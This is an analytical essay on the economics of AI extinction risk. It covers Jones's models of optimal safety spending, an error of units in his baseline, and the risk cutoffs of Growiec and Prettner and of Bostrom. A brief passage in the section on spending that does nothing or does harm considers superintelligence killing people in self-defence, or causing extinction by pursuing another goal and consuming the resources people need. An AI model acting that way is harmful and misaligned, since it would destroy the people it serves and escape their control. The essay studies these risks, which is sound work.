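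At that level of spending the elasticity is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious guess. This is the main reason why the baseline is so much higher than 1.8 percent. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of output a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Reducible share φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Reducible share φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% |
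| Effectiveness ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Effectiveness ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Halving the VSL nearly halves the best level of spending. The length of the period affects total spending more than the yearly share. People would spend a total of about 85 percent of one year's output if the period is five years, and about two years' output if it is twenty, because they have longer to pay.

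The curvature of the utility function, γ, matters little here, although it is decisive for how much risk to accept. With the VSL held at $10 million, lowering γ from 2 to 1 raises the best share only from 15.8 to about 18 percent. The change is small because the person is giving up some of today's consumption rather than weighing death against enormous wealth, and both versions of the utility function are calibrated to today's consumption.

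The best level of spending rises and then falls as safety work becomes more effective, peaking when effectiveness, ξ, is a little below one-half. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the best level of spending, but raising it again to 0.8 reduces spending to 12.5 percent. A more effective technology makes each early dollar more valuable, but it also leaves less risk for later dollars to remove. The best level of spending removes only 15 percent of the reducible risk at ξ = 0.2, compared with 87 percent at ξ = 0.8. A low recommended budget can therefore mean either that safety work is almost useless or that it works very well.

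### A mismatch of units

The baseline result of 15.8 percent is too high, because people would pay more to reduce the risk than the reduction is worth to them. In the August 2025 slides, Jones restates the baseline assumption that spending a year's output lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A year's output is about $86,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 at a VSL of $10 million. In the baseline, people pay 158 percent of a year's output over the decade, or about $136,000 each, and the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Jones's own figure for the most they would pay to remove all of the reducible risk is 60 percent of one year's output.

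The equation mixes two units. Jones treats the decade as a single period, so spending of 1 means ten years' output. The value of life should then also be measured in decades of consumption, which would make it 12.2, but the equation uses 122, the value in years. It therefore includes the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one year of lost consumption.

With consistent units, 4.23 becomes 0.423, and the left side of the equation is larger than the right even when people spend nothing. The first dollar of safety spending buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best level of spending is zero. At a 1 percent risk, the best level is zero for every row in the table, though only narrowly for ξ = 0.8, where the first dollar buys 98 cents' worth.

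The figure of 15.8 percent is correct in this model for a risk of 10 percent. The other spending figures in the table are also correct for that risk, except those for different periods, which should be about 28 percent of output for five years and 6 percent for twenty. The remaining risk is ten times what the table gives. In the baseline, spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent.

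The cautious estimate also changes. Its total of $1,000 per person is 1.8 percent of one year's consumption, or 0.18 percent a year over ten years. That total is close to the roughly $1,200 per American that Shulman and Thornley's package of measures against catastrophes would cost. The cautious estimate stays above zero because its constant elasticity of 0.01 makes the first dollars extremely effective. The baseline does not stay above zero because its curve makes the first dollars only slightly more effective than the ones that follow.

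The figures in the table are from the March 2025 version of the paper. The August slides use the same values, and in January 2026 Gilson still reported an average of about 8 percent from Jones's simulations, which solve the same equation. The economists Chevalier and Lashkari have published detailed comments on the paper, but neither mentions the mismatch. The mismatch undermines the claim that a 1 percent risk justifies spending a large share of output, unless safety work is much more effective than Jones assumes. It doesn't undermine the general argument, since many researchers put the risk well above 2.4 percent.

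### Does money buy safety at a known rate?

Nobody has measured ξ, which describes what would happen if a society spent an entire year's output on AI safety. For the United States, that would be about $29 trillion. Real safety budgets are thousands of times smaller, so researchers could learn little about ξ from them even if they knew how much risk the spending had removed.

The shape of the curve matters as much as ξ. On Jones's baseline curve, an American programme costing $10 billion would lower a 1 percent risk by about 1 in 840,000. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, it would need to lower the risk by 1 in 65,000 to break even, about 13 times as much. Their full $400 billion package would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points on the baseline curve, while they assume at least 0.1 points. These two figures differ by a factor of about 20, and both are judgments. They don't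 measure the same thing, because the package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. If the first few billion dollars go to unusually good projects, a modest programme could be well worth its cost even though optimal spending on the baseline curve is zero.

There is better evidence on how to prevent an asteroid impact than on how to prevent an AI catastrophe. Chevalier, whose comment accompanies the paper, points out that the technology for removing the asteroid risk is much better, and better defined, than the technology for AI. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path, so engineers could see directly whether the method worked. AI researchers can't run a similar test because they have no harmless superintelligence to try their methods on.

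Researchers could still collect weaker evidence of how much safety spending reduces the risk. They could measure how much a given amount of safety work reduces dangerous behaviour in tests, though they would then have to guess how test results relate to extinction risk. They could ask forecasters to estimate the risk under several safety budgets, which would give numerical estimates, though these would still be opinions. They could also study how much accidents fell in aviation or nuclear power as safety spending rose, but those industries learned from their accidents, which would be impossible after an extinction.

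More recent models have not solved this problem. In an October 2026 paper, Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that builds up and makes AI less dangerous. Gan describes the numerical results as a scenario based on judgments about risk, not on estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

Chevalier also uses asteroids to infer what Americans have been willing to pay to avoid extinction. The chance that an asteroid destroys all or much of the United States is about 2.4 in a million each year, and Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which is an average of about 4,100 American lives. The work cost around $3 billion, so

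$3 billion ÷ 4,100 ≈ $0.75 million per life.

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person with 30 years left. The gap would be wider if Chevalier had counted more than ten years of protection. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not defend against asteroids, so public opposition does not explain the low spending. Chevalier suggests that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that they find very small probabilities hard to judge. In the second case, the low spending would be a mistake and would not show what safety is worth. The calculation is more useful for predicting what governments are likely to spend than for deciding what they should spend.

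### Spending that does nothing, or does harm

In Jones's model, more spending always lowers the risk. A commenter on the online discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) disputes this. The commenter observes that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of making it worse, and fears that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. Suppose that a project has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by only 0.02 points, so an analyst who assumed it would succeed would overstate its value fivefold.

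Lashkari raises the related problem that safety spending and AI development may not be separate choices. Most of the safety measures proposed in a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and others would also affect how AI develops. If a safety rule delays a useful product, the lost income is part of the rule's cost, but the model does not include it.

Gans goes further, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI's economic value is too high. If he is right, ξ is close to zero for a research budget, and the cost of safety is the income lost by slowing AI. But he seems to understate what researchers can try. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times article, describes current work on making AI systems follow human needs, understanding how they reach decisions and keeping control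 of them as they become more powerful. Gans is right, though, that nobody has shown how much any of this work lowers the risk of extinction.

Gans also doubts that superintelligence would kill people to protect itself, since people have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them. This argument addresses only killing in self-defence. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, AI can cause extinction without fear or hostility, by pursuing some other goal and using up the energy that people need. Gans expects the serious risks to come earlier, from malicious people using AI, and wants those risks to get more attention. On that view, much of the safety money should go towards preventing misuse.

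Uncertainty about effectiveness can favour spending less. Lashkari suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. One way to model it is to choose the policy that does best under the worst assumptions that seem plausible. If people are unsure only about p, they should plan for a high p and spend more. If they are also unsure about ξ, the worst case is that the danger is large and the money does nothing to reduce it, so they should spend the money on themselves instead.

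Another comment in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, written partly by an AI system, raises the question of whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. Charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. In the baseline, spending a year's output, $86,000 per person, lowers each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point, so averting one expected death costs $34 million. If an American programme also protected the other 8 billion or so people in the world, the cost would fall to around $1.5 million, still 300 times the charities' figure. The comparison matters to a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible, but it does not determine what people should spend on their own safety, for which they already pay far more than $5,000 per expected death averted.

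### Could anyone spend 15 percent of output?

One percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson, so 15.8 percent is about $4.9 trillion. That would pay for nearly five million workers at $1 million a year each, including computing power. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1 percent of output in 2025. Baseline spending on safety would therefore be roughly 16 times that investment.

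DT Next notes that Jones does not suggest how to spend even 1 percent of output. The article supposes that the money would pay for leading computer scientists, lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties, and computing power. None of these can expand quickly. Training researchers takes years, and a sudden increase in funding would raise the salaries of the few who already have the skills. Some of the new work would also be poor, or would be ordinary AI development labeled as risk reduction.

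The model leaves out these limits. In it, the effect of spending depends only on the total over the period, so a dollar is just as effective in the first month as in the tenth year, and spending 15.8 percent from the first day wastes nothing. If safety research can grow only gradually, the best plan would start smaller and rise, and would probably cost less in total. Gradual growth would also make the early years more valuable, because researchers trained then would be available for the rest of the decade.

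However, a society can give up a large share of output without spending it. During the pandemic, most of the cost came from economic activity that did not take place. Slowing AI, or limiting it to narrow uses such as medical research, would work similarly, and Jones lists both as possible strategies. It is easier to imagine giving up several percent of output through slower growth than through research grants.

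Jones's practical suggestion is much smaller than the baseline. He ends his slides by calling it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of output. In Gilson's article, he declined to name the correct figure when asked, but said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". On the baseline curve with consistent units, even $100 billion a year is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. It could be worthwhile at a lower risk if the first projects are much more effective than the curve implies.

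### A planner who would pay more

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* reports far larger sums. Its model has a benevolent planner who acts for all of humanity after AI has taken over the most important decisions in the economy. In the best case, which the paper calls "cornucopia", AI permanently serves human interests and consumption grows by 5 to 40 percent a year. The paper calculates what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of this outcome.

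The planner would pay a large share of consumption to remove even small risks. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies at the takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a further 1 percent chance that everyone dies 50 years later. The planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year to remove both risks. The exact share ranges from 12 percent to 98 percent, depending on growth and the discount rate. With growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, it is 25 percent.

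These figures are the most the planner would pay for complete safety. They are not comparable with Jones's recommended budget, because the model does not include how spending would reduce the risk. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but its calculation shows only that effective safety work would be worth a great deal. Whether more spending would produce such work depends on ξ, which the paper does not estimate.

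The sums are also larger than those in the worked examples with γ = 1, for two reasons. When γ is 1 and a risk p comes at the moment of takeover, the planner would keep a share of consumption equal to

e^(−p × (v + g/ρ))

where v is the value of a year of life today, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. The published results imply a v of about 10.8, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, g/ρ adds another 10, because extinction would also destroy the prospect of enormous wealth. The effect on willingness to pay is large:

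| Assumptions, with γ = 1 | Paid to remove a 1% risk | Paid to remove a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| v = 6, no growth | 5.8% | 45% |
| v = 10.8, no growth | 10% | 66% |
| v = 10.8, growth of 30%, discount rate of 3% | 19% | 87.5% |

Such payments would be less of a sacrifice than the percentages suggest. If consumption grows by 30 percent a year, people who give up a quarter of it return to their original level in about a year. But in Jones's baseline, people pay out of their present incomes, before AI has necessarily made them richer.

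*The Economics of p(doom)* links the figure of at least 10 percent to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent. This is misleading, because the planner's payment is for a world where AI has already taken over and the combined risk is about 2 percent. The paper reproduces LeCun's estimate by assuming only a 0.5 percent chance that AI arrives and takes over, and small risks after that. Someone who faced a total risk of 0.01 percent would pay only about 0.2 percent of consumption, even with v at 10.8 and growth at 30 percent. In another set of examples, where a very small risk recurs every year, the planner would sometimes pay less than 1 percent.

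The paper reports willingness to pay only for γ = 1. For higher values, it states that the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction, and it treats the results for γ = 1 as a cautious lower bound. But the results for higher values depend heavily on the level of well-being the paper assigns to death. It assumes that death is equivalent to living on one unit of consumption, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 of these units. For an American who consumes $47,000 a year, consumption would therefore have to fall to about $1 a year before life was no better than death.

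With γ = 2, this calibration makes one year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, while Jones infers from the VSL that it is worth 6. Without growth, the planner would give up 99.8 percent of consumption to remove a 1 percent risk, compared with 5.7 percent under Jones's calibration with the same γ.

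## How much risk to accept for faster growth

If spending cannot lower the risk any further, people still have to choose whether to use AI at all, and for how long. Jones studied this choice in 2023. In the cases here, AI's only benefit is making people richer. If it also lengthened their lives, they would accept much larger risks.

### When to switch AI off

Suppose that people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and carries an extinction risk p. When they switch the AI off, both the growth and the danger stop. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that people choose the number of years, T, in advance and face the whole risk at once. If they survive, they consume at the new level forever. They choose T to maximise

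e^(−pT) × u(e^(gT))

where the first term is the chance of survival and today's consumption is 1.

One more year of use adds a fraction g to consumption in every later year. It also brings a chance p of losing each of those years, and a year of life is worth v years of consumption. Another year of use is therefore worthwhile as long as g is greater than p × v, and people should stop when

v(c) = g / p

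The size of the population and the discount rate do not matter, because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

If growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent, people should stop when v reaches 10. It starts at 6, and how long it takes to rise depends on the curvature, γ:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
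| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent.

The gamble is a good one for people with γ = 1, whose expected well-being rises from 6 to 6.7. For people with γ = 2, expected well-being rises only to 6.08 even if they stop the AI at the right time, and it would fall to 4.7 if they ran the AI for 40 years.

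People with γ = 1 would choose to stop at the one-in-three risk, but they would accept a higher risk if their only choice were to take or refuse the whole 55-fold rise in consumption. They should then accept any risk up to 40 percent, because the rise would increase their well-being from 6 to 10.

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, people should never switch the AI on, whatever their γ. The first year of use adds 10 percent to consumption, but the expected loss of life is worth 2% × 6, or 12 percent. This comparison is the same for every γ because γ affects only how v changes as people get richer, and v always starts at 6. Starting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent. With γ = 1, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 40 years at a yearly risk of 1 percent to 20 years at 1.25 percent and under 7 years at 1.5 percent.

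The starting value of v matters just as much. If v is 4.5, which follows from the newer figure for US consumption, people with γ = 1 should run the AI for 55 years at a 1 percent risk and for five years at 2 percent. If v is nearly 11, as it is when people discount later years of life by 3 percent, they should not run it at either risk.

Faster growth greatly raises the accepted risk with γ = 1 but hardly changes it with γ = 2. Suppose AI brings growth of 30 percent a year at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. People with γ = 2 should run the AI for five years, compared with 4.5 years with slower growth. People with γ = 1 should run it for 80 years, taking a 55 percent total risk of extinction, and the survivors would consume about 26 billion times as much as people do today. It is hard to say what that would mean for their well-being, because there is no evidence from anywhere near that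 level of wealth.

Rich and poor people should also disagree. With γ = 2, someone who consumes twice the American average has a v of 13 and should refuse even the 1 percent yearly risk. Someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and should accept a 2 percent yearly risk for about five years. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to take the risk, but an extinction risk would also fall on people who did not accept it.

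Jones's example makes AI look better than it is, because it leaves people with no growth at all once they switch the AI off. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a commentary on Jones's paper for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and spreads the risk over the period of use. In a case with γ just above 1, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. AI then adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy the ordinary growth too. When γ is exactly 1, the stopping rule becomes

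v(c) + 0.02/ρ = 0.08/p

where ρ is the discount rate. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, people who discount the future by 5 percent a year should run the AI for 16 years, and those who discount it by 2 percent should run it for ten. At a discount rate of 1 percent, they should not start.

### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, people either adopt AI permanently, which raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, or never adopt it. Adopting it carries a one-time extinction risk p at the start, and Jones calculates the highest p that people would accept.

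The arithmetic is short when γ = 2. Well-being is 7 − 1/c, so it can never exceed 7. Jones assumes that the weight of each later year falls by 2 percent a year, half of it from background mortality and half from discounting. If everybody enjoyed the maximum well-being from today, the total would be 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. The actual total is lower because well-being starts one unit below the ceiling, and the gap closes as consumption grows:

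without AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − p) × 341.7 is more than 325, which is true when p is below 4.9 percent. If AI instead made consumption unlimited immediately, the total would be 350 and the cutoff would be 7.1 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year therefore gives people two-thirds of the most that extra consumption could add to the total.

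| γ | Ceiling on well-being (today = 6) | Share of the ceiling reached today | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 6% | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 7 | 86% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 92% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 in place of γ = 1. Well-being has a ceiling when γ is 1.01, but it is so far above today's level that people should still accept a 93 percent risk for unlimited consumption. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on how close people already are to the ceiling than on whether one exists. *The AI Dilemma* puts Americans close to it when γ is 2 or 3, so even infinite wealth can add little to their well-being.

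Ordinary growth lowers these cutoffs considerably, because people who turn AI down would still become seven times richer within a century with growth of 2 percent a year. If consumption instead stayed at today's level without AI, the total would be 300 rather than 325, and the cutoff for unlimited consumption would be about 14 percent rather than 7.1 percent.

Patience also changes the cutoffs, lowering them when γ is 2 or 3 and raising them when γ is 1. Jones tries reducing the weight of later years by only 0.55 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The cutoff for unlimited consumption then drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent with γ = 3. Patient people give more weight to the distant future, when ordinary growth will have brought them near the ceiling anyway. AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction would take away that whole future. With γ = 1, there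 is no ceiling and the gains from faster growth never run out, so the same change raises the cutoff for 10 percent growth from 36 to 60 percent.

All the cutoffs assume that everyone's consumption rises equally. If half the population gained nothing from AI, that half would have no reason to accept any risk, and with γ = 2 the cutoff for society as a whole would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent.

These one-time cutoffs come from the 2023 working paper, and Jones seems to have lowered at least one of them since. Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides summarising the published paper, still gives 33 percent for γ = 1 but gives "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The 2023 cutoff for γ = 3 was 1.9 percent, which fits, but the cutoff for γ = 2 was 4.9 percent. A change in the model could explain the difference. Houlden describes a later draft in which society may discount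 the lives of future generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their own future. In the 2023 model, making people more patient lowers the cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9 to 2.4 percent, so a lower discount rate for society could have a similar effect. The 4.9 percent figure is therefore best read as an illustration, but the cutoff falls steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 2 in both versions.

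*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) says Jones found that explosive growth outweighs extinction risk only if γ is close to 1 or people expect to live much longer. This is roughly right for risks of 5 or 10 percent, but growth of 10 percent a year is worth a 1 percent risk even when γ is 2 or 3.

### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner calculate the same kind of cutoff in *The Economics of p(doom)* and get far lower answers when γ is above 1. Their planner compares a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with a takeover that either kills everyone immediately or leads to rapid growth forever. With 30 percent growth after a takeover and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk if γ is 1. If γ is 1.5, the cutoff in their table is 0.0028, or 0.28 percent. Their text mistakenly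 gives it as 0.0028 percent, apparently because of a slip with the percent sign.

Even 0.28 percent is surprisingly small next to Jones's 4.9 percent, because a lower γ should make people accept more risk, and 30 percent growth is a bigger prize than 10 percent. The cause is the utility function, which Growiec and Prettner do not fit to the value of a statistical life. With γ = 1.5, their function is

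u(C) = 2 − 2/√C

and its ceiling is 2. Death again counts as living on one unit of consumption, and the results again imply that people today consume about 47,000 units. The square root of 47,000 is about 217, so people today are only 2/217, or 0.0092, below the ceiling. Adding up the years as before gives

without AI: 2/0.03 − 0.0092/(0.03 + 0.00875) = 66.43

with AI: 2/0.03 − 0.0092/(0.03 + 0.15) = 66.62

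The difference is about 0.28 percent of the total, which matches the figure in their table. The table's entries for γ = 1 and γ = 2 are also consistent with 47,000 units.

On this scale, people have already reached 99.5 percent of the greatest well-being that money can bring, so the extra income from AI could add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 432 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. At consumption of $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million for each year of life and nearly $700 million for an American with 40 years left. A worker with these values would demand about $69,000 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, while real workers accept about $1,000.

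Changing the function so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and leaving the growth and discount rates alone, gives very different cutoffs:

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Value of a year of life it implies | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 432 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

Their conclusion that a planner with γ of 1.5 or 2 would tolerate almost no extinction risk therefore depends on a value of life far above any that economists have inferred from people's choices. The cutoffs still fall as γ rises, but only from 59 to 7.8 percent, rather than to one in 87,000.

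The same problem affects another of their results. They calculate how long humanity would have to survive after an AI takeover for the takeover to be worthwhile, if extinction were certain to follow. With γ = 1.5, growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the answer is 196 years. At that discount rate, everything after year 196 has only 0.28 percent of the total weight, so losing it for certain is as bad as an immediate 0.28 percent risk of losing everything. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the answer falls to 63 years. Many people alive today would still be alive then, and a lot of them would object to the bargain. It counts as worthwhile only because a 3 percent discount rate gives their later years so little weight.

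Growiec and Prettner also write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. Their table supports this when γ is 1 or less. But when γ is 1.5 and growth is 30 percent, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent lowers the cutoff from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, for the same reason that patience lowers Jones's cutoffs when γ is above 1.

### What evidence could settle the curvature

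Fitting both models to the same value of life removes most of the disagreement between them, but it doesn't settle the value of γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* tries values from 0.7 to 2, which it says comfortably cover the estimates in the literature, and prefers a value above 1. It cites, among other studies, Robert Hall's 1988 paper on how people shift consumption between years. A person with a high γ dislikes consuming much more in some years than in others, so economists can infer γ from how people save, as well as from the gambles they take with their income.

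The trouble is that ordinary gambles hardly distinguish between values of γ that lead to opposite conclusions about AI. Suppose that someone who consumes $56,000 a year faces an even chance of losing a tenth of it for good. To accept the gamble, they would need an equal chance of gaining

- $6,200 a year if γ is 1
- $7,000 if γ is 2
- $8,000 if γ is 3.

A person who should accept a 36 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth and one who should accept at most 4.9 percent differ by $800 on a smaller gamble. The difference grows with the size of the gamble, but nobody offers people gambles that could make them 55 times richer for life.

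EPA's estimates of how the VSL rises with income are more directly relevant, because they reflect how people trade money against survival. In Jones's function, the income elasticity of the VSL is γ + 1/v. When v is 6, EPA's highest elasticity, 1.0, implies a γ of about 0.83, and its lower ones imply a γ below 0.25. Taken at face value, these estimates do not support a γ as high as 1.

Few people would accept what a γ of 0.83 implies. If AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk, v never gets near 10, so people should never switch the AI off. Extinction would eventually be certain, but each extra year would still raise expected well-being, because the survivors' wealth grows faster than the chance of surviving shrinks. Someone can avoid this conclusion by denying that we can learn about enormous wealth by comparing today's richer and poorer people, or by denying that expected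 well-being is the right guide to such gambles. Choosing a γ above 1 also avoids it, but that again means choosing the assumption to get the desired answer.

We can also think about γ by asking how much enormous wealth would improve life. A year of life at 55 times today's consumption is about 67 percent better than a year today if γ is 1, and 16 percent better if γ is 2. A person with 40 years left should therefore be willing to give up 16 years for such wealth if γ is 1, but fewer than six if γ is 2. Researchers could survey people about this choice, but the answers would be hypothetical, and respondents would have to imagine a life that nobody has lived.

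The ceiling may also rise. Houlden cites an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that someone with unlimited money can live better today than a thousand years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and machines to buy. AI might invent many more. If it immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 17 percent. An estimate of γ based on what people can buy now doesn't account for such a rise in the ceiling.

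Another objection is that a measure of how people treat their own money should not determine how much extinction risk humanity accepts. Growiec and Prettner raise it against their own model, which assumes that people's willingness to shift consumption over time also determines their willingness to risk extinction. They call this "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat the results with caution. In their other paper, they argue that having children offsets individual deaths but not extinction. People might therefore reasonably be more cautious about extinction than about dying themselves.

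This objection is partly mistaken about what γ does. In Jones's models, γ measures how good extra consumption is, while v measures how bad death is and comes from the risks of death that people accept at work. If extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, the remedy is to raise v, because raising γ would mix the fear of extinction with a claim about wealth. With γ = 2, doubling v from 6 to 12 lowers the cutoff for 10 percent growth from 4.9 to 2.6 percent.

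The people who decide whether to build advanced AI may also have a lower γ than everyone else. Jones told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who tolerate more risk than the average person may be more willing to take these gambles. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. They interpret the results with γ of 1 or less as describing what such people might do. Those results don't show how much risk the rest of the population should bear, since the rest would die too if the gamble failed.

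Existing evidence on γ is most useful for judging small increases in consumption. People with γ = 2 should switch the AI off once consumption has risen 57 percent, an increase well within the range of American incomes today. If γ is 1, the stopping point is a 55-fold rise, which is far outside that range. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, someone who thinks the two values are equally likely maximizes expected well-being by stopping after about ten years, having taken a total risk of about 10 percent. That is well short of the midpoint between 4.5 years, the best time to stop if γ is 2, and 40 years, the best if γ is 1.

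## Lives that AI might save

AI might also save lives. A system able to raise growth to 10 percent a year could probably help to cure cancer and heart disease too. If a statistical death counts the same whatever its cause, an analyst has to set the deaths that AI would prevent against the deaths it might cause. At a VSL of $10 million, cutting each person's yearly risk of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is worth

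0.5% × $10 million = $50,000 per person

every year, which is nearly as much as the average American consumes.

### Longer life and the acceptable risk

Jones adds this benefit to the single gamble of the 2023 paper, in which people either adopt AI permanently or never do. Background mortality without AI is 1 percent a year, so life expectancy is 100 years. If AI halves mortality, life expectancy doubles to 200 years and people should accept far more risk:

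| γ | Cutoff if AI only raises growth to 10% | Cutoff if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The arithmetic for γ = 2 is the same as before, except that with AI the weight of each later year falls by 1.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Total well-being without AI is still 325. With AI it is

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

and 1 − 325/458 is 29 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the extra years. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be 26 percent.

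Longer life has this effect because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With γ = 2, even unlimited wealth can raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, while a second century of life adds as much as the first. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how many years people live. In slides from July 2025, Jones observes that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters. If AI brought an extinction risk of 0.4 percent a year but cut other deaths from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, each person's yearly risk would fall from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

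Jones told Stanford's business school that the size of the jump was a surprise. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth instead of half, to 0.9 percent a year, the cutoff with γ = 2 would still double, to about 10 percent. A life expectancy of 100 years is too long for people who are already adults. If they have 40 years left and AI raises that to 80, the cutoff is about 40 percent. But the model assumes that mortality falls as soon as people adopt AI and would never fall without it.

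The second assumption matters most for people who care about the distant future. When AI only makes people richer, giving the future more weight lowers the cutoff for γ of 2 or 3, but Jones finds that it raises the cutoff when AI also halves mortality. In the version with unlimited consumption and γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. With this extra weight on the future, the weight of later years falls by 0.55 percent a year without AI and by 0.05 percent with it. Adding up all the years gives 1/0.0055, or about 180, without AI and 1/0.0005, or 2,000, with it. The future with AI is worth 11 times as much, so a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it is enough to justify the risk.

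Part of this result comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore also considers a world that lasts 10,000 years, with a million births every year and no discounting of the future. Halving mortality there raises the population from 100 million to 200 million, and the cutoff is about 50 percent.

Even the 50 percent cutoff assumes that without AI, nobody would find the same medicine in 10,000 years. If ordinary research would find it in a century, AI would double the population for only the first 100 of those years, and the cutoff would fall to about 0.5 percent. People who care about the distant future should therefore accept a large risk only if AI is the only way to get the longer lives.

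### Bostrom's case for launching

Bostrom makes the case for taking the risk from the interests of people alive today. Bostrom starts from these premises:

1. Only people who already exist count.
2. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. This is roughly the difference between world life expectancy, 73, and the median age, a little over 30.
3. With superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.
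4. Launching it either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or succeeds.
5. Every year of life has the same value.

Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left, the limit is 33 percent. Bostrom considers 1,400 years cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

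The limits rise if life after the launch is also better, and fall if people discount later years. The table applies Bostrom's formula with no discounting and with his middle rate of 3 percent a year:

| Years left after a successful launch | Discount rate | Cutoff if life is no better | Cutoff if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | None | 97% | 99% |
| 1,400 | 3% | 44% | 72% |
| 60 | None | 33% | 67% |
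| 60 | 3% | 15% | 58% |

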